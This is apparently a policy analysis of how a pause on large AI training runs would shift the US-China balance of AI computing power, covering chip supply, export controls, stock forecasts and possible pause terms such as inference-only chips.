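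A loss of financing could reduce chip building more than a drop in customer demand. Anthropic's five biggest computing deals would cost an estimated $103 billion a year once delivered, while its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. It has some time to close that gap because it holds $131 billion in cash, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Other builders depend more on borrowing. Newcomer's *After Anthropic Euphoria* cites a report that investment firms had yet to pay out any of the roughly $500 billion in data-centre loans they promised in August. If a pause made lenders doubt future revenue, they could stop projects that customers still wanted.

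Even if half of the freed chips had no other use, the American stock would be only about 12% smaller after two years. The reduction would probably be less, because so much demand is unmet and so many contracts are fixed. A five-year pause would outlast many of today's contracts, so investors' expectations would matter much more.

### Whether Chinese factories would still sell every chip

Chinese factories would very probably sell every AI chip they could make, with or without a pause. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts. Ma reports that SMIC is already shifting capacity to Chinese customers because their demand is growing faster than that of other customers. SMIC's co-chief executive expects computing chips to remain scarce even after the supply of AI memory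 catches up with demand in mid-2028.

The Chinese government adds to this demand. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) says the government has told data-centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese suppliers. It has reportedly also told AI laboratories to use Chinese chips for inference, while considering letting them have Nvidia's H200s for advanced research and development. Direct support for the chip industry runs to tens of billions of dollars.

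If a pause also bound China, this division of work would protect Huawei's sales, because halting large training runs would mainly free Nvidia chips. Some laboratories might then use those chips for inference instead of buying from Huawei, but the shortage is severe enough that other customers would probably buy Huawei's chips. In a US-only pause, Chinese laboratories would need even more chips for training, but higher demand alone could not remove the memory and yield limits on chip production.

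China could respond to a pause by spending more on its chip industry. In a two-year pause, the extra spending would probably add little in time, because installing production lines and finishing chips takes so long. Converting existing CXMT lines to HBM looks like the quickest option, but even 10,000 extra HBM wafers a month for a full year would increase China's stock by only about 3%.

### What weaker American orders could free for China

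If American companies bought fewer chips, their suppliers might have HBM, chipmaking machines and engineers to spare. Export controls would still prevent Samsung and SK Hynix from selling HBM directly to China, so the memory could reach China only through smugglers or inside finished chips that the United States allowed Nvidia to sell.

Smuggling even a small share of Nvidia's HBM to Huawei could noticeably raise Huawei's chip output. Nvidia should have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2028, so diverting 1% of Nvidia's supply would give Huawei 11% more. This would add about 100,000 H100-equivalents to Huawei's output that year, with almost no effect on Nvidia.

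There is little sign of spare memory so far. SK Hynix says it has effectively sold out through 2029. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations* reports that the American memory maker Micron has contracts for more than 75% of its deliveries in fiscal 2027. Nvidia has already committed to buying much of the memory it expects to need, so if its customers cut their orders, surplus memory might first build up at Nvidia rather than reach other buyers.

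According to the same article, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that several chipmakers were planning production around orders from the same few customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, suppliers could later have unsold capacity even without a pause, and a pause would increase it.

A pause would probably affect the supply of machines and engineers more slowly. If TSMC or Samsung delayed expansions, ASML could deliver permitted DUV machines to Chinese customers sooner. But Chinese memory makers already have large stockpiles, and new machines take time to bring into use. Laid-off engineers could take jobs in China, as some former ASML staff have done, but suppliers are very busy and there is no evidence yet of large layoffs.

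Chipmakers would also have more reason to lobby for sales to China. Hopper chips sold there brought in only about 2% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October. If Nvidia's data-centre sales fell by 10%, it would lose almost $11 billion a quarter and have much more to gain from reopening the Chinese market. Newcomer notes that Nvidia and AMD also sell many chips to Asian cloud companies that serve Chinese customers, and that new American rules threaten those sales too. Whether lobbying worked would depend on the government.

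### How export rules could change

The starting assumption should be that the rules stay the same during a pause. But a change in the rules could affect China's computing power faster than its factories can. The chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and the H200s waiting in Hong Kong together amount to almost twice Huawei's expected output for 2026.

A pause could strengthen the case for loosening chip controls. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* (February 2026) argued that strict controls made sense mainly if the United States was about to build AI far more capable than people, and that otherwise they would only shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. This argument extends naturally, though speculatively, to a pause, since halting large training runs would delay such AI.

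The essay's premise that AI progress had levelled off now looks wrong. By November, Lotz was reporting industry concern that AI models' capabilities were outgrowing people's ability to control them. A government that paused training for that reason probably wouldn't want to help a rival train similar models. The essay also quotes a Foreign Affairs article by the former national security adviser Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, who recommend controls on every part of the chip supply chain if superintelligence is achievable.

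Tighter rules seem more likely than looser ones in a US-only pause, when American politicians would worry most about China catching up. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in November that Congress increasingly agreed on limiting chip exports, but he said this before any pause. The rule on rented compute and the MATCH Act also predate any pause, so their effects belong in the forecast without a pause unless a pause changes when they take effect or how strictly the government enforces them.

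Bresnick expects China to keep subsidizing its own chipmakers through any temporary loosening of the rules, because Beijing knows that the United States could cut off supplies again. If he is right, imported chips would add to China's domestic output instead of replacing it.

### Whether Nvidia's chips would improve more slowly

Lower sales could eventually make Nvidia develop new chips more slowly, but it has a lot of money to protect that work. A 23% fall in revenue would be about $27 billion a quarter. In the quarter to October, Nvidia made a net profit of $65 billion and returned $28 billion to shareholders, so it could absorb most of the loss by paying shareholders less. It would have more trouble if sales fell suddenly while it still had to pay for parts it had promised to buy.

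A two-year pause would also end too soon to change the design of most chips sold during it. Rubin is already shipping, and much of the design work on Feynman, due in 2028, is probably well under way. A long pause could have more effect by changing what customers want. If they bought chips only for inference, Nvidia might put more effort into memory speed and less into linking tens of thousands of chips for one training run. This is speculation, but worth considering for a pause of five years or more.

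### Signs of each effect within a year

A sign counts as an effect of the pause only if it differs from what forecasters expected without a pause, so they would need to record their forecasts for orders, prices and output before the pause began. The sizes in the table are rough inferences for a two-year pause.

| Channel | Possible effect | Signs within a year |
|---|---|---|
| American demand | US stock up to 23% smaller, probably much less | Nvidia's supply commitments fall; Anthropic ends its SpaceXAI agreement and nobody else rents the chips; rents for B300s drop |
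| Chinese demand and state support | Chinese stock about 3% larger for each extra 10,000 HBM wafers a month, sustained for a year | CXMT converts more lines to HBM than forecast; Beijing announces new chip subsidies that refer to the pause |
| Spare foreign supply | About 100,000 H100-equivalents a year for each 1% of Nvidia's HBM diverted to Huawei | SK Hynix has unsold HBM; smuggled HBM gets much cheaper; new Ascend chips contain recent Korean memory |
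| Export rules | More than 1 million H100-equivalents gained or lost by China | Washington issues more licences for chips and rented compute, or refuses them; Beijing admits the H200s in Hong Kong |
| Nvidia's chip development | Very little in two years, more in five | Nvidia cuts research spending or delays Feynman beyond 2028 |

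## Calculating the compute balance when the pause ends

If American chip building continued, the US lead in computing power would grow from about 10 to 1 in January 2027 to roughly 24 to 1 after a two-year pause. After a four-year pause it would be about 11 to 1, on forecasts that favour China. If American output stayed at its 2026 level, the lead would barely change after two years but would fall to between 3 to 1 and 4 to 1 after four. Published forecasts get much rougher after 2028, and a figure for 2036 is little more than an illustration.

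### The stock formula

The stock on the day training resumes is:

closing stock = opening stock − opening chips since retired + the part of each year's additions still working

Additions include imports as well as chips a country makes. The calculations below assume every chip lasts five years, which is within the usual range of three to six. If the American stock grew by a factor of 2.5 each year before the pause, about 2 million of its 36 million H100-equivalents would retire by the end of 2028 and 14 million by the end of 2030. China would lose about 0.3 million of its 3.6 million by the end of 2028 and 2 million by the end of 2030.

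Every chip in the opening stock is gone after five years, so the result of a ten-year pause depends only on the output of the last five years. A mistake in counting smuggled chips in 2025 therefore has no effect on it. Chinese companies might keep old chips running longer because they have so few, but even if they retired none in four years, their stock at the end of 2030 would be only 6% larger.

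### How much Nvidia and Huawei make

Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei 0.88 million. Its median estimates for 2028 are nearly 100 million for Nvidia and about 1 million for Huawei, but the Huawei figure counts only chips with Chinese HBM. Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, Nvidia's output in these years is more than 20 times what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM.

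Epoch AI's 2030 figure for Huawei, 12 to 18 million, is much rougher. Epoch AI assumes that Chinese memory makers will have 18 times as much HBM capacity at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. It also assumes that Huawei will make only the Ascend 980, whose speed and amount of memory it had to guess. There is no matching forecast for Nvidia, so Epoch AI compares Huawei's 2030 output with Nvidia's 2028 output.

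In December 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a separate forecast that starts from the number of chips instead of the supply of memory. In his median case, Huawei makes 1 million chips in 2026, half of them 910Cs and half 950s, and 2 million 950s in 2027. At about 0.8 of an H100 for each 910C and 0.5 for each 950, that comes to 0.65 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 1 million in 2027. His high case doubles both totals. Epoch AI's figure of 0.88 million for 2026 lies between the two cases.

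In McGuire's median case, Huawei's output falls to 1% of Nvidia's in 2027. That implies Nvidia will make about 100 million H100-equivalents that year, a year sooner than Epoch AI expects. McGuire assumed that Nvidia would make 50% more chips each year and release a faster one on schedule. Epoch AI has since noted reports that the largest systems built on the next chip, the Rubin Ultra, have been delayed until 2028, so Epoch AI's later date looks more likely.

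A third estimate, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), is lower for Huawei. Feith told senators that IFP expects the United States to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300s in 2026 and Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. A B300 does 8-bit arithmetic about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so Huawei's range is about 0.16 to 0.4 million H100-equivalents. Using IFP's estimate instead of Epoch AI's would lower China's opening stock by 13% to 20%.

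### From two companies to two countries

Both countries have chip designers besides Nvidia and Huawei. McGuire estimates that Google's chips in 2025 had 34% as much computing power as Nvidia's, and that 300,000 Cambricon chips would add 12% to his high estimate for Huawei. He concludes that counting every designer would increase the American lead, but the totals used for the opening balance suggest that it would make little difference. World sales of about 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026 would be 30% more than Nvidia's output, and by the end of 2025 the other Chinese designers had sold 29% as much computing power as Huawei. Counting them would therefore raise both sides by about 30% and leave the ratio almost unchanged.

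Some of that world output goes to countries other than the United States. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week* reports Epoch AI's finding that the United States received 78% of the world's new AI computing power in the first half of 2026, up from 60% to 63% a year between 2022 and 2024. Multiplying Nvidia's 23 million by 1.3 and then by 78% gives about 23 million, so additions to the American stock are about equal to Nvidia's total output.

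Huawei can also keep making chips that don't use HBM, such as the 950PR. At 750,000 chips a year, these would add 0.4 million H100-equivalents to China's compute in 2027 and about 0.8 million in 2028, once the faster 960PR replaces the 950PR. Smuggling would add another 0.5 million a year if it continues at its 2025 pace. The table leaves out chips rented abroad because the new American rule is meant to end most of those rentals.

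| Year | Nvidia, and additions to US stock (millions) | Huawei (millions) | Additions to Chinese stock (millions) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 23 | 0.88 | 1.6 | Epoch AI for both companies |
| 2027 | 48 | 0.8 | 1.5 | Both companies interpolated |
| 2028 | 100 | 1.8 | 2.8 | Epoch AI, plus 0.8 million Huawei chips without HBM |
| 2029 | 100 | 5.2 | 7.3 | Nvidia held at 2028 level, Huawei interpolated |
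| 2030 | 100 | 15 | 20 | Nvidia held at 2028 level, middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range for Huawei |

The interpolated figures assume steady growth between the years on either side. For Nvidia in 2027:

√(23 × 100) ≈ 48

The estimate for Huawei's HBM chips in 2027 uses the same method, applied to the 0.12 million H100-equivalents it can make with Chinese HBM in 2026 and the 1 million in 2028. Huawei's total falls slightly in 2027 because its stockpile of foreign memory runs out. If customers do supply Korean memory for the Ascend 960DT, the total will be higher.

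### Three cases for American output and export rules

In the first case, American building continues as in the table. In the second, additions to the American stock stay at 23 million a year, for example because lenders stop financing data centres. In the third, American building continues, but the US loosens its export controls and China accepts the chips. For 2027 and 2028, the third case uses McGuire's scenario in which Nvidia sells China 3 million H200s in one year and 4.5 million the next. It then keeps imports at 4.5 million a year. It subtracts the same amount from the American additions.

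Calculating the balance after a ten-year pause also requires output figures for the 2030s. No one has published usable ones, so the table below holds both countries' additions at their 2030 levels. Stocks are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Length of pause | Case | US stock | Chinese stock | US lead | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, January 2027 | – | 36 | 3.6 | 10 to 1 | 32 |
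| Two years | US building continues | 182 | 7.6 | 24 to 1 | 174 |
| | US output stays at 2026 level | 80 | 7.6 | 10.5 to 1 | 72 |
| | Controls loosen | 174 | 15 | 12 to 1 | 159 |
| Four years | US building continues | 370 | 33 | 11 to 1 | 337 |
| | US output stays at 2026 level | 114 | 33 | 3.4 to 1 | 81 |
| | Controls loosen | 354 | 50 | 7 to 1 | 304 |
| Ten years | US building continues | 500 | 100 | 5 to 1 | 400 |
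| | US output stays at 2026 level | 115 | 100 | 1.2 to 1 | 15 |
| | Controls loosen | 478 | 123 | 4 to 1 | 355 |

Dividing Nvidia's output by Huawei's helps to check results like these. Nvidia's 2026 output is about 1.5 times the optimistic projection of Huawei's 2030 output (23 ÷ 15), and Nvidia's 2028 output is about seven times that projection (100 ÷ 15). Someone who claims that Huawei will nearly match Nvidia by 2030 may be comparing Huawei's future output with Nvidia's current output.

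#### How likely the second case is

The second case is much more severe than it sounds, because Nvidia's unit sales would have to fall by more than half for its output to stay level. Nvidia should sell 5.9 million chips in 2026. In 8-bit arithmetic, one of its Rubin chips is equivalent to nearly nine H100s, so 23 million H100-equivalents would be 2.6 million Rubins. If Nvidia instead sold 5.9 million Rubins a year, it would add about 52 million H100-equivalents a year, and the US lead after two years would be about 18 to one.

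By reducing American demand, a pause seemed likely to leave the US stock of chips at most 23% smaller than it would otherwise be. That would also leave a US lead of about 18 to one, compared with 24 to one without a pause, though the lead would still have grown from its starting level. SemiAnalysis's 28% cut to its forecast of chip spending in 2028 would lower the lead in the first case to about 20 to one, with or without a pause.

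#### What loosening the controls could do

Sales of H200s would roughly double China's stock after two years. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* argues that such sales would add to China's total supply and do little to slow its efforts to make its own chips. If so, the calculation should add the imports to Chinese output without lowering the estimate of that output.

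The sales could also be much larger. According to McGuire, China provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. If 20% of the American additions in the first case went to China instead, China would get about 30 million H100-equivalents in two years. The US lead would fall to about four to one, which is lower than it would be after four years of uninterrupted American building. No plausible increase in SMIC's or CXMT's output could reduce the lead as much in that time.

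In late 2026, the US was tightening its chip controls. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, a reprint from The Economist, cites IFP's estimate that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. Tencent's president has told analysts that the company will train its models more slowly. If enforcement also ended smuggling from January 2027, China would have about 6.6 million H100-equivalents after two years instead of 7.6 million, and the US lead in the first case would be about 28 to one.

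### Whether a longer pause favours China

In the first case, the US lead grows for two years and then shrinks, because China's memory makers need time to expand while Nvidia's next chips are already in production or on order. On these numbers, a short pause would end when the US lead is near its largest, and a long one would give China time to narrow it.

The later decline depends heavily on assuming that Nvidia's output stops growing in 2028 and that Huawei reaches Epoch AI's optimistic figure of 15 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Epoch AI considers a tenfold increase in CXMT's HBM capacity reasonable, compared with the 18-fold increase for China as a whole in the optimistic scenario. Scaling Huawei's 2030 output down in proportion gives about 8 million H100-equivalents.

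| Lead after four years if US building continues | Huawei makes 15 million in 2030 | Huawei makes 8 million in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's output stays at 100 million | 11 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| Nvidia's output grows 50% a year after 2028 | 16 to 1 | 25 to 1 |

In the last of these combinations, a four-year pause ends with about the same ratio as a two-year pause. The claim that time is on China's side after 2028 therefore assumes that China's growth will speed up while America's slows down. That may happen, since SemiAnalysis now expects much slower growth in chip spending than it used to. But to make 15 million H100-equivalents a year, Huawei would also need far more advanced wafers from SMIC, which may not be available.

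In the second case, by contrast, the US lead hardly changes in the first two years because both countries' compute stocks roughly double. It then falls quickly. A short pause widens the gap only if Americans keep building.

If the pause lasts ten years, the compute balance at the end depends almost entirely on growth rates in the 2030s. If China's yearly additions grew 20% a year after 2030 while America's stayed at 100 million H100-equivalents, China would have 214 million at the end of 2036, and the US would lead by 2.3 to one. If American additions stayed at 23 million a year instead, China would lead by nearly two to one. If both countries' additions grew 20% a year, the US lead would stay at five to one. Chinese lithography machines could make fast growth possible by then, but China would narrow the gap only if its chip production grew faster than TSMC's and Nvidia's.

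### Three meanings of "catching up"

Catching up during a pause may mean that the ratio of US to Chinese compute would fall, that the absolute difference would shrink, or that China would have enough chips to train a particular model. The same pause can meet one of these definitions and fail another.

Policymakers usually use the ratio. According to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, proposed keeping China's total AI computing power below 10% of America's. China is already at that limit on the opening figures. In the first case, it would have about 4% of America's computing power after two years and 9% after four.

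The absolute difference is harder for China to reduce than the ratio. Between the second and fourth years of the first case, the US lead falls from 24:1 to 11:1, but the difference nearly doubles, from 174 million to 337 million H100-equivalents. To shrink the difference, China would have to add more chips each year than the United States, after retirements, and it doesn't come close to that before 2030 in any of the cases. The difference matters most for uses that grow with the number of chips, such as running AI workers across an economy.

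#### Enough chips for one large run

China is much closer by the third meaning. In 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If all of Huawei's 2026 output trained one model for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, meaning 40% of the chips' peak speed, the total would be:

880,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁷ operations

The largest training run that Epoch AI had estimated by September 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The chips Huawei produces in a year could do six times as much computation, or about 12 times as much with 8-bit arithmetic.

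This overstates what Huawei's chips could do for training. About 380,000 of the 880,000 H100-equivalents are 950PRs, which have slow memory and are meant for the first stage of inference. Without them, about 500,000 H100-equivalents remain, enough for 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations. At the 30% utilisation that Huawei reported for its Pangu model, the total falls to 1.3 × 10²⁷, which is still more than twice the 2025 record.

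The larger difficulty is getting the chips into one place. They belong to many competing companies, and no one has reported training a model on anything like that number of Ascends. ChinaTalk argues that connecting four or ten times as many chips, as Nvidia's Jensen Huang suggested China could, would require these rivals to concentrate their computing power more than any American laboratory does. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 950DTs give a better idea of what one company could use. At 30% utilisation and 16-bit precision, they would need about eight months to match the 2025 record.

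Huang's argument is stronger for one training run than for a whole industry. Heim, who led research on computing power at RAND's technology and security centre, similarly argued in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* in April 2025 that export controls affect a single training run less than they affect everything else a country wants to do with AI. He also predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. But Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, so having enough chips for one run was not enough to reach the frontier.

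A pause also makes the most difference under this meaning of "catch up." McGuire reports that the computing power used for a frontier training run has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. If that trend continued from the 2025 record, the largest run would use about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in January 2027 and 5 × 10²⁸ in January 2029. A pause that bound both countries would keep the largest run near 3 × 10²⁷ operations while China's stock of AI chips kept growing.

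| | Largest run (operations) | H100-equivalents needed for 100 days at 40% | Share of Chinese stock on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 0.9 million | 24% |
| January 2029, after a pause | 3 × 10²⁷ | 0.9 million | 12% |
| January 2029, without a pause | 5 × 10²⁸ | 15 million | 200% |

A pause would therefore let Chinese training runs reach the size that American runs had reached before it began. The trend may not have held even without a pause, since it would require fast growth in spending on single models. China's gain would also be brief. In the first case, an American run could be 24 times as large as a Chinese one if each country used the same share of its stock of compute when training resumed.

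### Turning a ratio into months

Most arguments about a pause measure the lead in months, so the compute ratio has to be converted into months. According to ChinaTalk, IFP estimates that the 16-fold advantage in computing power that leading American laboratories have over Chinese ones should give them a lead of about 13 months. The 16-fold figure accounts for the computing power that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) says that IFP based its estimate on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score.

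Sixteen is four doublings, so on IFP's estimate each doubling of the ratio is worth a little over three months:

lead in months = 13 × log(ratio) ÷ log(16)

The same ratio gives a longer lead if progress is slower. At McGuire's growth rate, the computing power of frontier runs doubles about every six months. Counting only that growth, each doubling of the ratio adds six months to the lead, so 16 to one gives two years. IFP's shorter time probably also reflects better software, which each year reduces the number of operations needed to reach the same capability. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says that a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years. The same advantage gives about one year at IFP's rate and about 20 months at the slower rate.

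| Balance | Ratio | Months of lead at IFP's rate | Months at six per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 10 to 1 | 11 | 20 |
| Two years, US building continues | 24 to 1 | 15 | 28 |
| Two years, US output stays at 2026 level | 10.5 to 1 | 11 | 20 |
| Four years, US building continues | 11 to 1 | 11 | 21 |
| Four years, US output stays at 2026 level | 3.4 to 1 | 6 | 11 |

Because the conversion from ratio to months is based on doublings, even large changes in the ratio have a small effect on the number of months. Increasing the American lead from 10 times to 24 times adds only four months at IFP's rate. Cutting it from 11 times to 3.4 times removes about five and a half months.

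The conversion is imperfect because IFP compared laboratories, while the ratios in the table compare whole countries. The formula also treats all H100-equivalents as equally good for training, which they aren't. By this formula, losing the rented quarter of its computing power would set China back by just over a month. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Zhipu has already delayed releases for lack of chips, and that China's lag could grow to about nine months, from between three and six. Limits on learning from American models account for part of that increase, but rented Nvidia chips may also be more useful for training than their share of the total suggests.

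Another weakness is that "months behind" can mean two things. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes how long ago the leader was where the follower is now from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. IFP's figure is the first kind. The two are equal only if both sides move at the same speed, which they clearly don't in chips. Assuming 2.5-fold growth a year, the US stock was at China's January 2027 level of 3.6 million H100-equivalents in about mid-2024, two and a half years earlier. Even with Epoch AI's optimistic figure for 2030, China would not reach the US's January 2027 level of 36 million until early 2031, four years later.

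The evidence on models also can't confirm the formula. Epoch AI finds an average lag of seven months, with a range of four to 14. IFP explains the difference between that average and the formula's 13 months by estimating that Chinese laboratories regain about 6.5 months through distillation, or training their models on the outputs of American ones. That fits the average, but so would smaller effects from both chips and distillation. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives the same 16-fold advantage and 6.5-month lag, but it isn't independent support if it took them from IFP.

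It is also unclear how many months of lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could slow down. None had a clear answer.

### Could the United States slow down and stay ahead?

ChinaTalk argues that slower American progress could slow China too, even without an agreement with China. It starts from Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month American lead and adds two months, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. Chinese laboratories also depend on that lead for more than distillation. They can adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, and buy training data and practice tasks cheaply a few months after American laboratories paid full price. If American progress slows, they have less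 to copy.

The evidence for copying is fairly good. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, also from The Economist, reports that five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from Anthropic's models in five months. It also says a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from a stronger DeepSeek model. Because both models were DeepSeek's, the result shows how well distillation works but not how much of China's progress comes from America. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, estimates that without distillation China's lag of three to six months could almost double.

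ChinaTalk also argues that giving up some compute would slow progress relatively little. At IFP's rate, American laboratories would lose a little over three months of their lead if they gave up half of their compute, and 6.5 months if they gave up three-quarters. With ChinaTalk's figure of a nine-month lead, they would still be ahead in either case.

This reasoning suits a slowdown better than a complete halt to large runs. A laboratory with half its compute still makes progress, but one that can't train a larger model has to rely on smaller runs and better use of the models it has. Chinese laboratories could also keep copying existing American models by collecting their outputs, until they had learned most of what they could from them. Anthropic says that its new defences have cut the data distillers take by 90% to 99%, but it doesn't expect them to work indefinitely. Other knowledge spreads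 without access to a model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

A rough calculation suggests that a two-year pause that bound only the United States would be too long. IFP's rate implies 3.7 doublings a year of compute or its equivalent in better software, so a nine-month lead is worth about 2.8 doublings. McGuire's trend explains two of the 3.7, leaving 1.7 a year for software. China's stock of chips would double about once in two years. If Chinese software also improved at 1.7 doublings a year, Chinese laboratories would reach the American level in about 15 months. If it improved half as fast because there was less to copy, they would need about two years. They might catch up sooner by moving chips from inference to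 training.

A pause that bound both countries would remove that danger, apart from what China could do below the threshold or in secret. Chinese models would probably move closer to the best American ones, which would have stopped improving through larger runs. Once training resumed, the larger American stock would again allow larger runs and more experiments. But the first of those runs would take months to complete, so the 15-month lead that the formula gives for a 24-to-one ratio would not appear immediately.

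## Choosing pause terms that hold or shift the balance

If a pause left chip factories unrestricted and kept export controls, American computing power would grow from about 10 times China's to 24 times in two years, so Beijing would have good reason to refuse it. Negotiators could hold the ratio near 10 by letting China buy more chips or by limiting chip production in both countries. Selling chips would require little inspection of Chinese factories, but Congress is moving towards tighter export controls. Limiting production would require foreign inspectors inside Chinese logic and memory plants.

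### Keeping export controls while factories run

Amodei's position is close to this, although he proposes pacing instead of a halt. In his September essay, he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (reported in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also asked for a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Anthropic had earlier told the Trump administration that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment helped establish America's lead. If a crackdown ended all smuggling, the lead after two years would be about 28 to 1.

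According to Stan, China's commerce ministry replied that the essay showed the United States was trying to dominate AI. The state newspaper Global Times then interviewed three researchers. One of them, Xiang Ligang, said that Amodei accepts the need for Chinese cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Another, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. The ministry was answering a company executive, not an American offer. These remarks are also better evidence of the official line than of independent Chinese opinion, although the numbers support Xiang's complaint.

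*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause as a game between a leading country and a follower. Both gain from pausing because it lowers the risk of catastrophe and saves development costs. Gan assumes that each country keeps its share of strategic control. That assumption looks doubtful if factories run freely and the controls stay, because the American share of the two countries' combined computing power would rise from 91% to 96% in two years.

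These terms would give inspectors no right to enter a Chinese factory, since making chips would be legal. Hidden production would matter mainly if China used the chips for a secret training run. To match the largest run expected by January 2027, about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, in one year at 40% utilisation, it would need:

3 × 10²⁷ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds) ≈ 240,000 H100-equivalents

That is about 480,000 Ascend 950DTs. At the yields assumed for 2026, making them would take 24,000 logic wafers and 190,000 HBM wafers. Spread over a year, the logic would need 2,000 wafers a month, about a quarter of what SMIC might use for Huawei's phone processors. The memory would need 16,000 wafers a month, more than half of what SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to be starting each month by the end of 2026. The memory would therefore be harder to hide, unless China used smuggled Korean stacks, of which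 it would need about 2.4 million.

The chips would also need about 360 megawatts of electricity at the rate xAI's Colossus uses. But China could divert chips it already has instead of making new ones in secret, and factory inspections can't catch that. 240,000 H100-equivalents are only about 7% of its expected stock in January 2027.

### Trading looser controls for Chinese participation

If Beijing won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently second, Washington could offer more chips or chipmaking machines in return for a pause. The argument for this is that countries with similar computing power have less reason to fear that a pause will lock in a disadvantage. Opponents argue that Washington's bargaining power comes from its export controls. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend extending the American lead partly to increase US leverage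 in international negotiations. Chhabra told senators that China meaningfully lags in computing power but not in energy or talent. If he is right, chips are the most valuable thing Washington could offer.

These arguments are compatible if Washington is willing to relax the controls at some point. Controls can make Beijing want a deal, but they can't produce one if American negotiators refuse to give up any part of them.

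Equal computing power would also make an agreement harder to enforce. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Cooperation in his example requires at least 6.9 months to respond to a secret advance, so equal computing power would make the deal unworkable from the start unless monitoring became cheaper or the two sides valued the agreement more. The numbers are illustrative, but terms that make China more willing to sign would also give Washington less time to react if China cheated.

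A deal could aim for a stable ratio instead of equality. If American building continued, the number of chips that would have to go to China over two years is the x in:

(182 − x) ÷ (7.6 + x) = 10

Selling China 9.6 million H100-equivalents, or about 6.5% of the chips the United States would otherwise add, would bring China's computing power to about 10% of America's, the limit that Moolenaar proposed. Without further sales, growing Chinese production would reduce America's lead to about 8.5 to 1 after four years, so most of the sales would have to come early.

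Chips are a safer concession than chipmaking machines. Most chips wear out or become obsolete within six years, but a machine can help a factory make new ones for much longer. Allen thinks Chinese chipmakers might be at or near parity with the world's best if the United States had not blocked their access to EUV machines and other advanced tools. Renting China computing power located outside the country would be safer still, because the United States could cut off access if China broke the agreement.

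Beijing may not want the concessions Washington could make most easily. In 2026 Beijing kept most of the licensed H200s waiting in Hong Kong while supporting its own chipmakers. It would probably value immersion machines, servicing and spare parts more than chips, but the MATCH Act would restrict these. Nvidia would welcome a deal based on chip sales, but Congress probably would not.

Sellers would know how many chips they had shipped, so inspectors would mainly need to estimate what Chinese factories added. A modest error would change the lead only slightly. If China hid 1 million H100-equivalents of its own output, the lead after two years would be 9.5 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. Making that many with Chinese HBM would take about 800,000 HBM wafers at 2026 yields, more than the forecast for all Chinese chips finished in 2028.

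The greater danger is that China would take the chips and then leave the agreement. Selling them in instalments would limit the loss.

### Ending production of chips that can train models

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from universities including Berkeley, Stanford and Oxford proposed a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. As inference-only chips became plentiful, countries would phase out the older ones. Three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, say in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

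#### How an inference-only chip would work

An inference-only chip would restrict some of the operations needed for training. Designers could also make it run only approved models, or build one model's weights permanently into the silicon. TrendForce (2026) describes chips of this last kind, made by Taalas, which store the weights in read-only memory and the data that changes in fast memory on the same chip. These chips have a limited market today because laboratories replace their models often, but a long pause would make them more attractive.

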